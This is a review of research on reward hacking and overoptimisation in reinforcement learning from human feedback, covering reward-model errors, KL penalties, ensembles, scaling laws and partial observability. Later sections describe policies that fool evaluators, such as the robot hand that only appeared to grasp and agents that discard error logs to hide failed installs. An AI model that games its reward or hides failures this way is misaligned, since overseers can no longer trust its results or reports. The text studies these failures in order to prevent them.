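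The reward models' fit to the labels did not reveal which agents would fail. Each tie adds a loss of at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so the share of ties sets a floor for the average loss. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the games that collapsed, the loss came fairly close to this floor. In Enduro it was more than four times the floor, but the agents played well. Points are rare in the first two games, so many pairs of clips were ties and few labels concerned the moments that matter. In Enduro, points accumulate continuously, and the evaluator's choice between two clips often depended on a single point. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes.

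Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising a simplified reward. The Atari results support only the weaker claim that it can happen, since Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in the other six games, at least within 50 million steps.

### New agents on finished rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on the retraining test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In one experiment with the Half-Cheetah robot, they trained each reward model on 2,000 simulated comparisons and varied how much the original agent practised between batches of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward models, and then five new agents on each.

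When the original agents practised for longer, they improved but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues think this is because most of the clips showed good running after 8 million steps of practice, whereas after 1 million they ranged from bad to good. A reward model trained mostly on good running can distinguish a good run from a slightly better one, but it has little basis for judging which of a new agent's early, flailing movements are improvements. The new agent can therefore fail because of poor guidance, even if the learned reward has no loophole. If this explanation is right, discarding old comparisons, as the 2017 system did on Atari, would make a reward model even less useful to a new agent. McKinney and colleagues did not test that, and extra practice did not have the same effect in a small grid world.

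Loopholes did appear in another grid world, of 20 by 20 cells, where a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room, where the agent earns reward, from an outside one. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons showed little of the outside room, and the reward network's scores for it were close to arbitrary. Sometimes an outside cell scored higher than any inside cell. When the reward came from a single network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

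Averaging helps because the networks make different mistakes where they have no data. If the mistakes were independent, the average of five networks would vary less than half as much as a single network. The original agents, trained alongside the reward model, did about equally well with or without averaging, so the usual evaluation, which tests only those agents, would not have shown the benefit.

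McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model is useless for training a new agent, the method has learned a policy and not a reward. Someone who only wants the trained agent can throw the reward model away, but the distinction matters to anyone who later wants to use the same reward with a better learning algorithm. It also matters when developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, as they often do with language models.

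A learned reward may pass the retraining test and still fail when agents train for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used simulated comparisons to learn corrections to faulty hand-written rewards. New agents could reliably learn from the corrected rewards. Training them for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in simulations of road traffic and pandemic lockdowns, but in a simulation of insulin treatment it eventually made the patient's results worse.

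### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Robotics developers increasingly fine-tune policies on ready-made reward models that score camera images of an attempt against a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of one such model, Robometer, to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same.

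Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real arm, making 120 attempts for each row of the table. The last row is for a repaired version of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, repaired | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied with Robometer. Checking its accuracy beforehand would not have helped much either. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but this fell to 54 percent, barely better than chance, when the failures were all wrong-drawer ones. The overall figure was high because most failures got nowhere and were easy to recognise.

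The wrong drawer did not even need the top score. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. When training moves a policy only slightly, the relative rate at which a kind of behaviour $c$ becomes more common is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[\hat r],$$

its average learned reward minus the average over everything the policy does. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both far above the average, so both replaced the attempts that got nowhere. Under stronger optimisation the highest scores matter most, as they did for the rubbing robot. In two runs with a more restricted kind of policy, wrong-drawer failures took over and success fell.

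This rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so developers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong in a task where the arm had to stack a red cube and not a decoy. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent, and in the other two it eliminated them. The check takes at most 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. However, it works only if somebody knows which failure to look for and the starting policy already produces it. The table-wiping robot's rubbing would most likely not appear in 512 attempts.

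The repair removes the undeserved credit. After each simulated attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it was and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images, in which an arm that opened the upper drawer appears to have done nothing.

### Comparisons that keep arriving

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. If the reward model keeps training on new comparisons, they usually correct an exploit. When the agent uses the exploit, some clips of it reach the evaluator, who prefers the alternatives. The exploit's score then falls, and the agent stops using it. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples constructed to fool it.

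The correction takes time, because the exploit has to become common before it turns up in the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues reduced the labelling rate over training from roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps to about 5. Near the end, an exploit that filled a tenth of the agent's play would appear in about one labelled clip per 100,000 steps. When people did the labelling, they worked in batches about every six hours, and the agent took some 1.2 million steps between batches. Even with online feedback, the researchers sometimes saw the game score drop temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

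If an agent uses an exploit all the time, both clips in a pair will show it, so the reward model cannot learn from the evaluator's choice that the exploit is bad. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this by pairing the current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, which can be quite poor. Their method was much more stable than the 2017 method in three of four test environments. With the older method, performance could swing or decline as comparisons accumulated, so a developer without access to the true score would not know when to stop. This happened because a small change in the reward can greatly change which policy is best.

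Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a slower form of online feedback on language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers, training a new reward model and then training the policy on it. A much larger reward model stood in for the human evaluators. The gap between the learned reward and the larger model's score shrank over the rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three and some exploitation remained. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which fits McKinney and colleagues' view that a reward model needs to be trained on behaviour of every quality. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, because a policy that continued from the previous round often could not recover once it had learned to exploit a reward model. Exploitation may have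 persisted because four rounds are very few compared with the 500 updates in the Atari experiments.

All these repairs depend on an evaluator who notices the exploit and prefers the clip without it. In the experiments of Ibarz, Hatgis-Kessell, Wolf and their colleagues, the evaluator that made the repair was a program whose own score defined success, so it could not miss an exploit. Human evaluators can miss one, as they did with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp. They can also add loopholes when they reward steps towards a goal.

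Continuing to train a reward model makes matters worse if the feedback itself is faulty. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes reward models that learn from a faulty reward supplied by the environment. The researchers froze these models after an initial stage, because further training would have taught them the fault. Freezing was enough where the early data already captured the true reward, but not in Tomato Watering, a grid world in which visiting a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. There the observed score rose well above anything that real watering could earn, while real performance fell.

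Some developers now use a language model to look for exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a system for training language models in which another model periodically reads samples of the policy's output. It writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and a judge applies them to every later answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks, and some of the bad habits spread to most of the answers. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and gave better results. The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits that the system had found.

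## How far can a learned reward be optimised?

A developer who trains a policy against a frozen reward model has to decide when to stop. Stopping too early wastes some of what the reward model learned. Training for too long leads to *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the learned reward still rises while the intended reward falls. To find where that stage begins, researchers have to measure the intended reward repeatedly during training, which is expensive because it relies on human judgements. If people prefer one version of a policy to another 52 percent of the time, a single measurement needs about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish that preference from an even split with reasonable confidence.

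### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a simulated evaluator. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and optimised a language model's answers against each of them. Because the gold model can score any answer at almost no cost, they could track both its score and the smaller model's score throughout optimisation.

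They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To compare the two, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy $\pi_0$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

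The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier optimisation has made each answer $y$, taken over the answers that the optimised policy $\pi$ gives. If each of these answers has become ten times likelier, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.2 nats for two answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

### Two curves and their peaks

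Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants with different values for each method and reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the gold score climbs and $b$ how strongly the climb slows and reverses. The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

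Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$, with height $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\ln d-b$. Setting it to zero gives $\ln d=a/b-1$, so the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with height $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The table gives an example with made-up constants.

| | Best of $n$ ($a=0.6$, $b=0.15$) | Reinforcement learning ($a=0.6$, $b=0.2$) |
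|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 16 nats | 403 nats |

In the first column, picking from about 147 answers gives the best result. Picking from 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. The learned reward keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score cannot tell when the results have started to get worse.

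Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence to reach the same gold score, so a limit in nats chosen for one method does not suit the other.

Random error in the reward model can't explain why the curves turn down. Suppose the learned reward is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Then each extra point of learned reward adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

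### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while $b$ fell smoothly. Small reductions in $b$ matter because it appears in the exponent. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.18 raises the peak by about a quarter.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. It gained less because it started from better answers, but both policies peaked at almost the same divergence. The researchers caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

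With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons brought higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The comparisons had to be new, since training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the number of comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one by separating two budgets, the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt. They prove that no policy can improve on the starting policy by more than

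$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The term with $M$ arises because the comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. The term with $K$ arises similarly, since a budget of $K$ nats is about enough to pick the best of $e^K$ answers. Aouad and colleagues also show that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit. They advise letting $K$ grow with $\ln(pM)$, because a smaller budget wastes comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

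Even a modest gain appears to require many more comparisons. If we ignore $p$ and the constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by 22 percent and justifies only 4.6 more nats of divergence.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach. With their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this score, $\ln M$ 99.0 percent, $\sqrt M$ 80 percent and $M$ 57 percent. The gain clearly grows very slowly with $M$, but the exact form is less certain, because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better than $\ln M$ only for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels.

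Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the improvement may come from a greater variety of prompts. Their smallest dataset covered only two. They also only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and left policy training for later work.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The usual precaution in RLHF is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

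$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the policy will stay among answers that the reward model can judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the penalty it had paid along the way. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. At any given distance it raised the learned reward without raising the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

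*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail much more badly if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Each answer contributes to the KL divergence the logarithm of how much likelier it has become, multiplied by how often the policy gives it. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore give an enormously overrated answer so rarely that the penalty is almost zero, and still get a large average reward.

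Suppose the learned reward overrates an answer by more than $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Both rows of the table describe a policy that gives these overrated answers more often and otherwise behaves as before. The last column is for a different penalty, discussed below.

| Error above | Original chance | New chance | Added to the average reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
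| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | at least 10 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | at least 10 | 0.00015 | 100 |

The second policy answers exactly as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true quality has barely changed. If errors were not heavy-tailed and exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 10 nats in both rows.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They think real errors are probably not independent of true quality.

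Tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that current reward models are light-tailed. The scores that one model, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 generated answers were roughly normally distributed. A search for overrated strings found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Scores for random text were harder to interpret. The theorem shows that these bad policies exist, not that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper bound rules them out. Heavy tails are therefore a reason to check or cap a reward model's scores, but they are probably not the cause of the ordinary decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

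### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Penalising the *chi-squared divergence* can also discourage rare exploits. This divergence averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, rather than the ratio's logarithm, and subtracts 1. In the table, it stays at 100 when the KL divergence is almost zero. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_X$ on the starting policy's behaviour, the average error can rise by at most $\sigma_X$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

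Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on an existing method of this kind, called ORPO. They assume that the learned reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true one on the starting policy's behaviour. Many different rewards fit that description, and their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This amounts to maximising

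$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2},$$

where $\hat r$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. If $r$ is 1, the penalty disappears. At 0.4, the value they used for language models, the penalty has more than twice the weight of the reward.

In the language-model test, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the learned reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Scores are measured in standard deviations above the starting policy. The robust method improved the worst-case score from ORPO's −1.84 to −0.10, but its true score was 5.38, compared with ORPO's 8.30. Its true score was also lower than ORPO's in simulations of road traffic and tomato watering. In a pandemic simulation, however, the robust method reached 1.25, and ORPO did worse than the starting policy, at −1.04.

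The robust method thus gives up some performance, sometimes a lot, in exchange for protection against the worst case. The comparison put it at a disadvantage because the ORPO procedure uses the true reward to pick its value of $r$, which a developer could not do. But the robust method excels on the worst-case score, which it was designed to maximise.

### Ensembles and rewards with several parts

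Averaging several reward models removes only the errors they do not share. If each of $k$ models has errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

If five reward models have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of $0.77\sigma$, compared with $0.45\sigma$ for independent errors. At that correlation, adding more models cannot reduce it below $0.71\sigma$. Models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, using an ensemble raised the true score only slightly above the starting policy's. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the ensemble design they tested comes from Eisenstein and colleagues'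 2023 paper, subtitled "Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking".

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that a single score is the wrong form for a reward, since a policy can raise it by improving one quality and neglecting the others. Their reward model compares answers along three dimensions, and the training program puts the three on the same scale before adding them. If the differences between answers start to concentrate on one dimension, the program reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

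A version of Llama 3 trained in this way won 56.5 percent of comparisons against a reference model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length. Training with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, fitted to the same preference data, gave 41.9 percent. Two older training methods that combined the three dimensions into one score did not improve with the new reward model on this measure, so the gain seems to come from treating the dimensions separately during training. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the comparisons.

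### Training without a reward model

If errors in the reward model cause overoptimisation, leaving it out may seem to be the answer. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It uses the fact that the best policy for the KL-penalised objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

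$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the evaluators' choices. The policy therefore contains a learned reward, although no separate network computes it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. When the penalty was weak, performance peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that a comparison constrains only the relative probabilities of two answers, so the policy can shift probability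 to answers that nobody compared.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these results well, but a curve of the best-of-$n$ form fitted them about as well. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation, so Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they call overoptimisation "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes.

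### New comparisons between rounds

Reward models for language models, like the one in Pong, usually learn from the starting policy's behaviour, which is rarely very good. Several developers therefore collect new human labels between rounds of training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this approach as effective but slow and expensive.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds share a total distance $d$ equally, and each round behaves like the first, the final gold score is

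$$d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k).$$

This is $k$ times the gain from a single round of length $d/k$, so four rounds should reach four times the gain of one. That seems much too optimistic, since improvement levelled off after about three rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues themselves describe the equal rounds as a simplifying assumption.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much of the possible improvement repeated feedback can achieve. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger language model acted as the expert. It wrote a detailed assessment of each answer and scored it out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18, but took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The table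 shows how much of that improvement other methods achieved with fewer expert assessments, using a copy of the weaker model as the grader.

| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions or examples in its prompt | up to 35% | up to 35% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on new assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning needed 3 to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training for the stories and 10 times fewer for the plans. The results for new prompts again show that averaging can do little on its own. The main version averaged the grades from three different prompts, and the policy still overoptimised.

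New feedback also failed to prevent overoptimisation when the grader learned only the expert's scores and not the written reasons. After each update the grader agreed with the expert again, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the difference between the two fine-tuned graders is large. It suggests that the content of evaluators' feedback can matter as much as its frequency.

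### A gold model is not a person

Nearly all of these measurements treat the score of some "gold" model as the truth, which is convenient, but the gold model has faults of its own. Gao and colleagues show what one of their small reward models picked as the best answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 attempts it picked "A sponge", which is right. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer higher than the sponge, so the gold curve counts the change as an improvement.

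The gold model and the smaller reward models in that study also share a design and were all built from GPT-3 models. If they make some of the same mistakes, a policy can exploit those mistakes without lowering the gold score, so the true peak may come earlier than the measured one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could prevent their results from applying in real settings.

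Studies with human raters confirm the decline. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge summaries from policies optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation people liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Human ratings support the general shape of the curves, but they are too few and too noisy to establish the formulas or the constants.

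These experiments also cannot reveal the raters' own mistakes, such as rewarding the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

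## What happens when the evaluator cannot see everything?

In 2017, OpenAI trained a robot hand that won evaluators' approval by hovering between the camera and the object, so that it looked as if it was grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding white lines to the scene to show depth. OpenAI warns more generally that learning from human feedback works only as well as evaluators' intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

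A more accurate reward model would not have helped in the 2017 robot tasks, because the model learned only to predict the evaluators' choices. It took the robot's observations and actions as input, which may even have included the information about depth that the evaluators lacked.

The general problem is *partial observability*, meaning that the evaluator sees only part of what the agent did or caused. It is common outside robotics. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read. The paper also analyses the effects of training in such cases mathematically.

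### The return that training maximises

Let $\vec s$ be everything that happened in a trajectory and $\vec o$ the part that the evaluator saw. The *return* $G(\vec s)$ is the total intended reward over the trajectory. An evaluator who sees only $\vec o$ has to guess what happened, and Lang and colleagues describe the guess as a probability $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ for each possible sequence of events. They assume that the evaluator values $\vec o$ at the average return under this belief,

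$$\bar G(\vec o)=\sum_{\vec s}B(\vec s\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s),$$

and chooses between two clips according to the Bradley-Terry model, with these averages in place of the true returns.

The training program, however, fits its reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything. If observations are deterministic, so that the same events always look the same, then with unlimited comparisons the program learns the *apparent return* $G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\bar G(\vec O(\vec s))$, up to an added constant that does not affect the policy. Here $\vec O(\vec s)$ is what the evaluator sees when $\vec s$ happens. Training therefore maximises the average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, instead of the average true return, $J(\pi)$, which the designers wanted.

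For example, suppose a successful grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. When evaluators see the hand over the object, they think there is an 80 percent chance that the hand is holding it. A real attempt to grasp the object succeeds half the time and otherwise visibly fails.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
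| Hovers in front of the object | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Hovering gets the higher apparent return because it looks convincing in every clip. If the white lines let evaluators judge every clip correctly, the apparent returns become 5 and 0, and training selects the right policy.

The apparent and true averages would also agree if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the clip and reasoned perfectly about the environment. An evaluator who knew that this hand only hovers would value every clip at 0, even without watching it. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In practice, people judge clips because they don't know what the policy does.

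### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The last two columns of the table are averages of what Lang and colleagues call the overestimation and underestimation errors,

$$E^+=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

They write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the averages over the trajectories of a policy $\pi$ and use them to define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

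A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if evaluators overestimate it more than the reference policy and it also looks better to them:

$$\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

It shows *overjustification* if evaluators underestimate it less than the reference policy but it is really worse:

$$\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

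Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour each week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. Going through the work in detail for the whole hour would inform the supervisor better but waste the meeting.

The definition includes a reference policy because evaluators make some mistakes whatever the agent does. Scott Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, explains in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (AXRP, 2024) that the reference policy sets a baseline for human error. It also makes the definition causal, since one can then say that a policy causes more overestimation than the alternative would have.

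Lang and colleagues compare two policies under deterministic observations: $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which is optimal for appearances but not in truth, and $\pi^*$, which is optimal in truth but not for appearances. They prove that $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The reason is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

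Switching from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the difference between them grows. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so either overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with a higher apparent return. Overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with a lower true return.

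Lang and colleagues follow Park and colleagues in defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can do this simply because training selected for it, so the argument does not depend on what the agent intends.

The definitions also cover more than their names suggest. The hovering hand counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, because the average underestimate falls from 1 to 0 and the true return falls too, even though hovering does not justify anything. Overestimation is not always a sign of a bad policy either. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the evaluator overestimates an optimal policy, and others in which the evaluator underestimates a suboptimal one.

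Lang and colleagues extend the theorem to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The theorem still applies because the same mistaken judgements determine the reward implicit in the policy.

### When does it pay to hide an error?

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, which lets other programs use the card for computing. The evaluator sees only the log. Once the drivers are in place, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with a command that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the installation fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log looks as though the agent never tried to install CUDA.

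Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further $r$ because the user dislikes not being told. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator assigns probability $p_H$ to the agent having hidden a failure.

| What happened after the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | $1$ | $1-p_H(5+r)$ |
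| CUDA installed | $11$ | $11$ |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | $-4$ | $-4$ |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | $-4-r$ | $1-p_H(5+r)$ |

Hiding errors makes a difference to the evaluator only when the installation fails. It then looks better than an honest log if $1-p_H(5+r)>-4$, which means

$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If the penalty for hiding is 1 point, the threshold is 5/6, so the evaluator must be more than 83 percent sure that a silent log conceals a failure before the agent does better by logging honestly. If the penalty is 5 points, the threshold falls to 50 percent. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated choices with a range of penalties and levels of suspicion, the agents stopped hiding errors exactly where the formula predicts.

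Employing very suspicious evaluators is not always the solution. It works if CUDA is worth trying to install, meaning that the installation succeeds more than a third of the time. The next table shows average returns for $r=1$ when the installation works half the time and when it works one time in ten.

| Chance of success | Policy after the drivers | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
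|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install, normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install, normal log | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

In the upper half, a more suspicious evaluator solves the problem. In the lower half, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but no level of suspicion makes it stop. Stopping always leaves a silent log, which the evaluator may take for a hidden failure. Trying to install CUDA while hiding errors leaves the same log when it fails but occasionally succeeds, so stopping always looks worse. At 90 percent suspicion, training leads to overjustification, where the agent attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, and logs the failure, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

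The second example goes wrong at every level of trust. The agent has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, installing NumPy writes to the log only if it fails. The agent can also ask for a long report, which the user would rather not read. If the report carries a penalty of 1 and the installation works half the time, the default installation has the highest true return, at 3 points. Installing with a report returns 2.5, and stopping after Python returns 1.

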